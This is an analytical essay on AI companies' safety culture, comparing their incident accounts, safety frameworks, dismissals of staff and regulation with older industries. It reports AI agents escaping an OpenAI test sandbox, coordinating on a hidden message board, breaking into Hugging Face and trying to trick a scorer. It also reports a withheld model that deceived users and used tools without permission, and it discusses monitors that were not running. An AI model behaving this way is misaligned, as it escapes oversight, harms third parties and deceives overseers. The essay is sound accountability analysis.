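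| Promises kept when costly | The company follows a rule it published earlier, although it loses revenue or falls behind a rival | The company weakens the rule shortly before it would apply | Write conditions too vague to apply, or present an unavoidable delay as a sacrifice |
| Depth of incident reports | The report covers management decisions and ignored warnings, and the company later proves that it made the changes | The report stops at one person's mistake or at "culture", and recommends retraining | Publish a long report that admits only what outsiders already know |
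| Access for outsiders | Outsiders choose what to examine, speak to staff alone and publish without the company's approval | Outsiders see what the company selects, and it controls what they publish | Hire many outsiders for narrow tasks, so that none of them sees the whole |

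## How AI companies explain their own incidents

By late 2026, AI companies had explained enough of their own incidents for outsiders to compare them with companies in older industries. Depending on the incident, they blamed an employee, the user of a tool, a customer or the AI model itself. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, American developers have no federal duty to report incidents involving models they use only internally. Outsiders therefore often have to start from the company's own account.

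### An employee

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A spokesperson called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The leak did not expose customer data or Anthropic's model weights.

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, had a different emphasis. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*, he said that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and that the cause lies in the process, the culture or the infrastructure. He said that people had been doing a step by hand that should have been better automated, and that his team had since improved the automation. Both explanations can be true, but only Cherny's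 identifies what Anthropic should fix. His "never" goes further than a just culture, which still holds people accountable for recklessness, though nobody has suggested that anyone was reckless here.

Neither explanation accounts for why the step was still manual. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. Days before the March leak, Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a model that it thought posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Roy Paz, a security researcher, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to stop the leak, which is a bigger organisational problem than one employee taking a shortcut.

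Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed employees more directly. In February 2025 users discovered that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions and said that someone, whom it did not name, had circumvented its review process.

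The May explanation may well be accurate, but it raises the question of how one person could still change what Grok told millions of people three months after the same thing had happened. xAI then promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures did not prevent the next failure. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI did not say the update was unauthorised. Controlling who may change a chatbot does little good if nobody adequately tests the approved changes.

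### The user of a tool

In mid-December 2025, a service that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending went down in one region of mainland China. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

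Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. Kiro requires approval by default before it takes action, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a published rebuttal, Amazon added that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had prompted no customer inquiries. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

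The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests, since Amazon did not deny that the engineer was using Kiro. Amazon argues that anyone with the same permissions could have done the same damage with another tool or by hand. That is true, but the AI is irrelevant only if an engineer working by hand would have been about as likely to delete the environment.

Even if Amazon's account is correct, whoever set up the permissions made a mistake as well as the engineer. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. It had also been pressing staff to use Kiro, with a goal of 80% weekly use. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". It is unclear whether managers promoted the tool faster than they limited what it could do. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming the engineer also protects a product, as in Elish's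 moral crumple zone.

About three weeks later, according to the dates in Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Amazon published another rebuttal, this time about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the outages had involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none had involved AI-written code. But it also said that "our systems allowed" the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

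That concession is closer to what Amazon executive Dave Treadwell had told staff. In an internal note obtained by CNBC, he wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were not yet fully established (Fortune, 2026). The note shows that he was worried about an organisational weakness that the phrase "user error" leaves out, but it does not show that AI caused the outages.

### A customer

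Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he discussed ending his life. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

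OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that Raine had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the lawsuit quoted his conversations selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

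A legal answer is weaker evidence of a company's beliefs than a voluntary statement, because defendants can lose a defence by leaving it out. Even so, "unforeseeable" is hard to accept. In October 2025, a month before the filing, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published the estimate after Raine's death, but use on that scale cannot have been hard to foresee.

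His parents alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the organisational question is why nobody stepped in after so many flags. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Reading the terms of use would not protect a teenager from that weakness. The next month, the company introduced parental controls, which, like Instagram's, help only families that switch them on.

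### The model

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement to Fortune (2026). On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, OpenAI described the models' behaviour as "misaligned", meaning that it departed from what OpenAI wanted. It wrote that the incident showed that without proper safeguards, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

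Others went further and called the agents "rogue". In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objected that such language attributes the incident to the agents' autonomy and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they worked in. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) similarly criticised a United Nations scientific panel for discussing the incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight.

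The most detailed version of this criticism draws on a report from Princeton University. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They wanted investigators to start from what managers knew and decided. Most of the dates they used come from OpenAI's technical report.

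| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access | Did not shut the work down |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal service the agents used | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
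| 7 July | Leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew that the agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Let the tests continue |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, then to the breach | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

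OpenAI reported shutting down the whole family of models involved by 23 July, but found one more version still running on 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues therefore described a 64-day sequence of failures, which started on 26 May and includes the clean-up. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, 54 days after the first warning.

### Whether OpenAI should have stopped

Nguyen and colleagues describe the June alert as "overridden", which may be too strong. The on-call staff investigated it and made a judgement. The alert may look clearer now, after what happened two weeks later, than it did at the time. The test asked models to hack, so strange activity may have looked like part of the exercise.

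The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to defend, even without hindsight. The test measured whether models could find and exploit weaknesses, so OpenAI had reason to expect them to look for another. That made repairing the known weaknesses and carrying on less reasonable than it would be after an ordinary software fault. The models regained internet access by 8 July.

The decision also shows a breakdown in communication. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed or understand what it meant. Dunn's memo stalled in much the same way before Three Mile Island, although there were months to pass on his warning and only days to pass on OpenAI's June warning. OpenAI gave no reason in its timeline for the advice to continue and did not say who approved the restart.

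Even if management is to blame, engineers still need to understand why the model behaved as it did to prevent a repeat. OpenAI found that cheating and probing for weaknesses had increased while it was training the main model, because these behaviours sometimes earned rewards. But people were also responsible, since OpenAI chose the training tasks and the rewards. The hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the company let some agents use far more computing effort than its customers can. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

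Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI's later experiments partly support this, since the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran these experiments, so they may overstate how well the same protections would have worked in July. The agents had also used previously unknown software flaws.

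### What OpenAI admitted, and what nobody outside checked

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted several failings of its own:

- It had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests.
- It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
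- Weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, because a test cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. That reason does not apply to the monitors, since OpenAI could watch a model without stopping it from hacking. Uber likewise recorded its safety drivers on video but rarely watched the recordings.

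OpenAI described the missed warnings differently in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote "should have", which admits fault in a way that "could have" does not.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents' most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI gave the two organisations about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their private reasoning.

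But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the earlier decisions that critics most want explained. METR also said the analysis did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

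The outside reviewers therefore mostly studied the models, while OpenAI examined its own management. In August, the company said it was still reviewing how staff had handled the warnings. By November, it had dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

### What is old and what is new

Several of these explanations attribute the incident to an individual, as factory owners often did a century ago. Amazon blamed the engineer involved, xAI an employee who broke the rules, and OpenAI's lawyers a customer who misused the product. Each company then changed something it had always controlled, such as who could alter Grok's instructions or whether a second engineer had to approve access. These changes were at least stronger than reminders or retraining would have been.

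Blaming the model is newer. The Therac-25's faults were clearly its manufacturer's responsibility, but a "rogue" agent seems to make its own choices, so a company can blame it as it would blame a person. The closest precedent is Union Carbide's claim that a saboteur caused the Bhopal disaster. The same reply applies here, because safeguards exist to contain harm whoever causes it. OpenAI isolated its models because they might try to do things the company had not intended.

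Unlike Union Carbide's account, OpenAI's says that the company's own safeguards and responses failed. OpenAI also disclosed the May sighting and the June advice five weeks after it announced its involvement, whereas the nuclear advisory group took six years to revise its report on Chernobyl. Outsiders could not easily have discovered the sighting or the advice, and critics based much of their case on them. A company that only wanted to blame its models would have had good reason to leave them out.

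The disclosure leaves out who decided to continue, their reasons and the pressures on them. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Like the Kemeny Commission, these investigators will need internal documents, especially OpenAI's messages from 27 June to 7 July.

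## What AI companies promised and what they did

AI companies have put many of their safety promises in writing, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies later did. The record varies between companies, and at one company it varied within a single week.

### What the companies' documents say

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable for a failure. They described oversight mainly as internal committees and calls for selected kinds of regulation. They presented risk as large and urgent, and as something to manage through monitoring, testing and gradual release.

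According to De and colleagues, this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. They used critical discourse analysis, which involves looking for ways language builds authority, so another reader might interpret the same passages more kindly. Users and governments do share some responsibility for how people use AI. But the vagueness about who answers for failures matters whatever the companies intended, because nobody can hold a company to a duty it has not clearly accepted.

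The most specific promises are in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. It was written for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

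Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best practice any company had already promised on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find both known and unexpected dangers | 16% | 47% |
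| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge them and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Governance is the part closest to safety culture, and its criteria include risk culture, audit and board oversight. It is also where the median company was furthest behind the best practice. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Nobody yet knows how to measure some risks of advanced AI, but that doesn't explain this gap, since banks have appointed such executives for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

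The wording of the frameworks also left companies a lot of freedom. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not specify who would make the final decision. Several measured a company's risk relative to its competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking a promise.

These scores measure what the companies' documents say, not how the companies behaved. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. One of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the earlier paper that their benchmark came from, so companies could reasonably dispute what deserves a point. The researchers concluded that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to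 hold it to account.

No company did well in a broader assessment either. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. None got more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI that exceeds human abilities. The index covers some of the companies' conduct as well as their documents, but like the study of the White House commitments, it depends heavily on what companies disclose.

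### Promises that companies broke or loosened

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

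Outsiders could not check this promise as it was worded. OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had or when the 20% was due, and it published no accounts. Its managers may have meant to provide most of the computing power in later years, but with three of the four years left, they broke up the team that was supposed to use it.

AI companies have also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In 2025, several of these reports came late or not at all.

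| Model | What happened | Company's explanation or later action |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released in March; safety information followed about three weeks later | Called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Released in April without a safety report | Said the model was not at the frontier |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Released in July without a safety report | Published one in August, along with a framework it had promised for May |

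Google and OpenAI relied on terms they defined themselves. GPT-4.1 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI's best models, and a company has to set some threshold for which models need a report. But if it sets the threshold after building a model, it can always choose one that exempts the model. A late report is also less useful, because people are already using the model when they learn what the tests found.

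Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer required it to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped to encourage by example. It also said that one company could not achieve the highest levels of security without help from the rest of the industry and from governments, and that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

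The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023. The original promise was valuable because it would bind Anthropic even when stopping would hurt the company, and stopping hurts most when rivals keep going. One would expect a company with an imitation safety culture to remove the promise as its models approached the point where it might apply, but a sincere company that had come to believe a lone pause would make the world less safe would have removed it too.

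The way Anthropic made the change is better evidence of whether its commitment was genuine than the change itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of weakening its pledges quietly, but here Anthropic published its reasons and its chief scientist discussed them with Time magazine. A company that practised decoupling would have kept the impressive promise and ignored it when it applied. An earlier change fits the accusation better. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that required stronger security, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of the model by some employees.

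Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that had weakened companies' frameworks without a clear justification. They pointed out that unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic's 34% score is for the policy it replaced in February.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be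 unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to drop the release is among the best evidence in its favour. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer doing so for safety reasons, and the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and managers acted on them. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

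Several other explanations would make the cancellation less impressive:

- The model may have been a poor product. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or uses their accounts without asking, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too.
- The loss may have been small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted. By early December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.
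- The timing helped OpenAI politically. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump and OpenAI held its annual conference for developers. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

The political explanation is less convincing because the defects were serious. Deception and unauthorised action made the Hugging Face incident possible. After that incident, another escape would have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay, so even a purely selfish company had a strong reason to wait.

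These possibilities make the cancellation weaker evidence of a real safety culture, but it is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with a real safety culture would have cancelled the launch in 80% of such situations, and a company with an imitation of one in 40%. The likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise an outsider's estimate that the culture is real from 20% to 33%. Without the summer's incidents, the company with the imitation would have cancelled less often, so the same decision would have been stronger evidence.

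Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI published the bar before testing a model, outsiders could see whether it had applied the same one to the models it released.

### What Anthropic held back and refused

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company says it held Claude back partly to avoid setting off a race. Anthropic probably gave up a large early lead by waiting, but nobody knew then how popular chatbots would become. A small company with an untested product also had ordinary reasons to wait.

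In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and gave them time to use it to secure their software. Two months later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. The delay gave defenders a head start. It also publicised the model's power and still let Anthropic work with important customers.

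Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is harder to explain by self-interest. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The government threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other customers, but Anthropic still refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label.

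Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but the threat to its other business made the possible loss much larger. The refusal also brought benefits, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app charts within days and employees at rival companies supported Anthropic's position. Anthropic could not have counted on that reaction, and a company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the terms, as some of Anthropic's competitors did.

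The refusal shows that Anthropic would accept a loss to limit what a customer did with its model. It does not show a general commitment to safety, because it leaves open how Anthropic would act if its own tests threatened a profitable launch. Anthropic refused the terms two days after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An outsider who heard about only one of these events would get a misleading picture of how the company makes decisions.

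### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team that was promised a fifth of the company's computing power, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he also complained about computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but other people gave Fortune similar accounts of the computing power problem. The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned. The company apologised and released former staff from those terms.

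On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI.

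| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for the investigation. |
| Wang | Helped to lead work on arguments that a model is safe | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. It had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |
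| Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on agreements between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He shared material with outsiders only after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. |

They also denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra models. They said the article had hurt their work.

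OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. Safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, and a company that holds dangerous technology does need to control access to information.

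Outsiders therefore cannot tell who is right. Wang's case is the easiest to judge if her account is complete, because a just culture would not punish her mistake. If OpenAI punished her for that mistake alone, it gave other employees a reason to stay silent about theirs. But OpenAI alleges a pattern, so her account may leave something out. The dispute over Korbak and Balesni is about what the rules allowed at the time, and dated written rules could resolve most of it.

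Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage employees from raising problems. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell what they may safely do. The three, who are not neutral witnesses, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could have reduced employees' uncertainty by publishing rules for working with outside evaluators, as the three asked in their letter.

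Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety culture was genuine. According to the letter, 394 employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, and staff had until then been free to disagree openly about safety. So many employees would be unlikely to sign if they expected punishment. The three also called OpenAI's openness to outside investigators that summer one of their proudest achievements. They complained that this culture was changing, not that it had always been false.

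### What other insiders said, and how the companies replied

Two days after the dismissals became public, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, David Robinson, announced that he had left. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals.

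Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

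*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson's view that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He said they were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered large changes, let alone made them. By his description, OpenAI employed people who sincerely cared about safety but failed to meet the nuclear advisory group's requirement that nobody should have to work in undue haste.

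Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and he described the company from one position in it. He also gave a somewhat flattering picture of the older industries in his comparison. Nuclear operators and airlines learned much of what they know from accidents, including Three Mile Island and the crash near Dulles. AI companies may not be able to learn that way because, as Stelling and colleagues wrote, some failures could be irreversible or global. That supports Robinson's conclusion, but it also means that nuclear practice is not enough, because reactor designers know far more about how a reactor can fail than AI developers know about how their next model can.

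OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also promised tighter security in its research systems, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. OpenAI had paused training and held back a model in the previous two weeks. But its claim to keep its models' capabilities within what it can safely manage is hard to accept less than three months after the Hugging Face incident.

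Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described Robinson as one of a growing number of industry employees raising alarms. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "gambling with our lives". On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at both no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

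OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this last point, since the models that escaped were in an internal test. Holding back a launch therefore protects the public only if the company also controls what the model does before launch.

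Axios's report is difficult to interpret as evidence about culture. Worried staff may mean that managers ignore danger, as at Texas City, or that people notice danger and feel able to discuss it. The difference is whether the companies change their plans in response, and they told Axios only what they might do. The report also cannot show how many employees share these fears, because people who talk to journalists are not a random sample.

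### What California and the European Union require

Until recently, AI companies could change or ignore their frameworks without penalty. In late September 2026, AI executives signed another voluntary pledge at the White House. TechCrunch described the pledge as hastily written and non-binding. Koch (2026), writing from the perspective of people who help AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals exposed the risks of this voluntary approach.

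California and the European Union have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain any important change within 30 days, which would make it harder to weaken the framework quietly. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it applies directly to some safety statements.

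European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | EU law and code of practice |
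|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may see a summary |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation against certain safety staff and requires an anonymous internal channel | Signatories promise not to retaliate and to tell staff about their protections every year |
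| Risk culture | Not covered as such | Signatories promise to promote a healthy one |

The Californian fine is small for companies of this size. If delaying a launch cost $50 million, as in the earlier invented example, a company that expected a single $1 million fine would save $49 million by breaking its own framework. It would still risk its reputation, and a court might count several violations, as courts did with Meta. The European penalty is much heavier and could reach €600 million for a hypothetical company with €20 billion in revenue.

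A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can hardly break its word if it writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause." Stelling and colleagues noted that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The European code reduces this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

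An early dispute shows that compliance can depend on how a company words its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can take such a case to court. In Europe, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for about four months, since August 2026.

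SB 53's whistleblower protection covers safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. This matters for the OpenAI dismissals because, if Korbak or Balesni told an evaluator more than OpenAI wanted, the law would probably not protect them, even if the information was important for safety. Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees, and people with such access will hear things the company would rather keep private.

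The European code comes closest to regulating safety culture itself. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including managers who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that do not reward excessive risk, and internal reports that lead to action. It also mentions anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys are open to the same pressure as Norway's rail assessment, and employees who fear dismissal may not trust a promise of anonymity.
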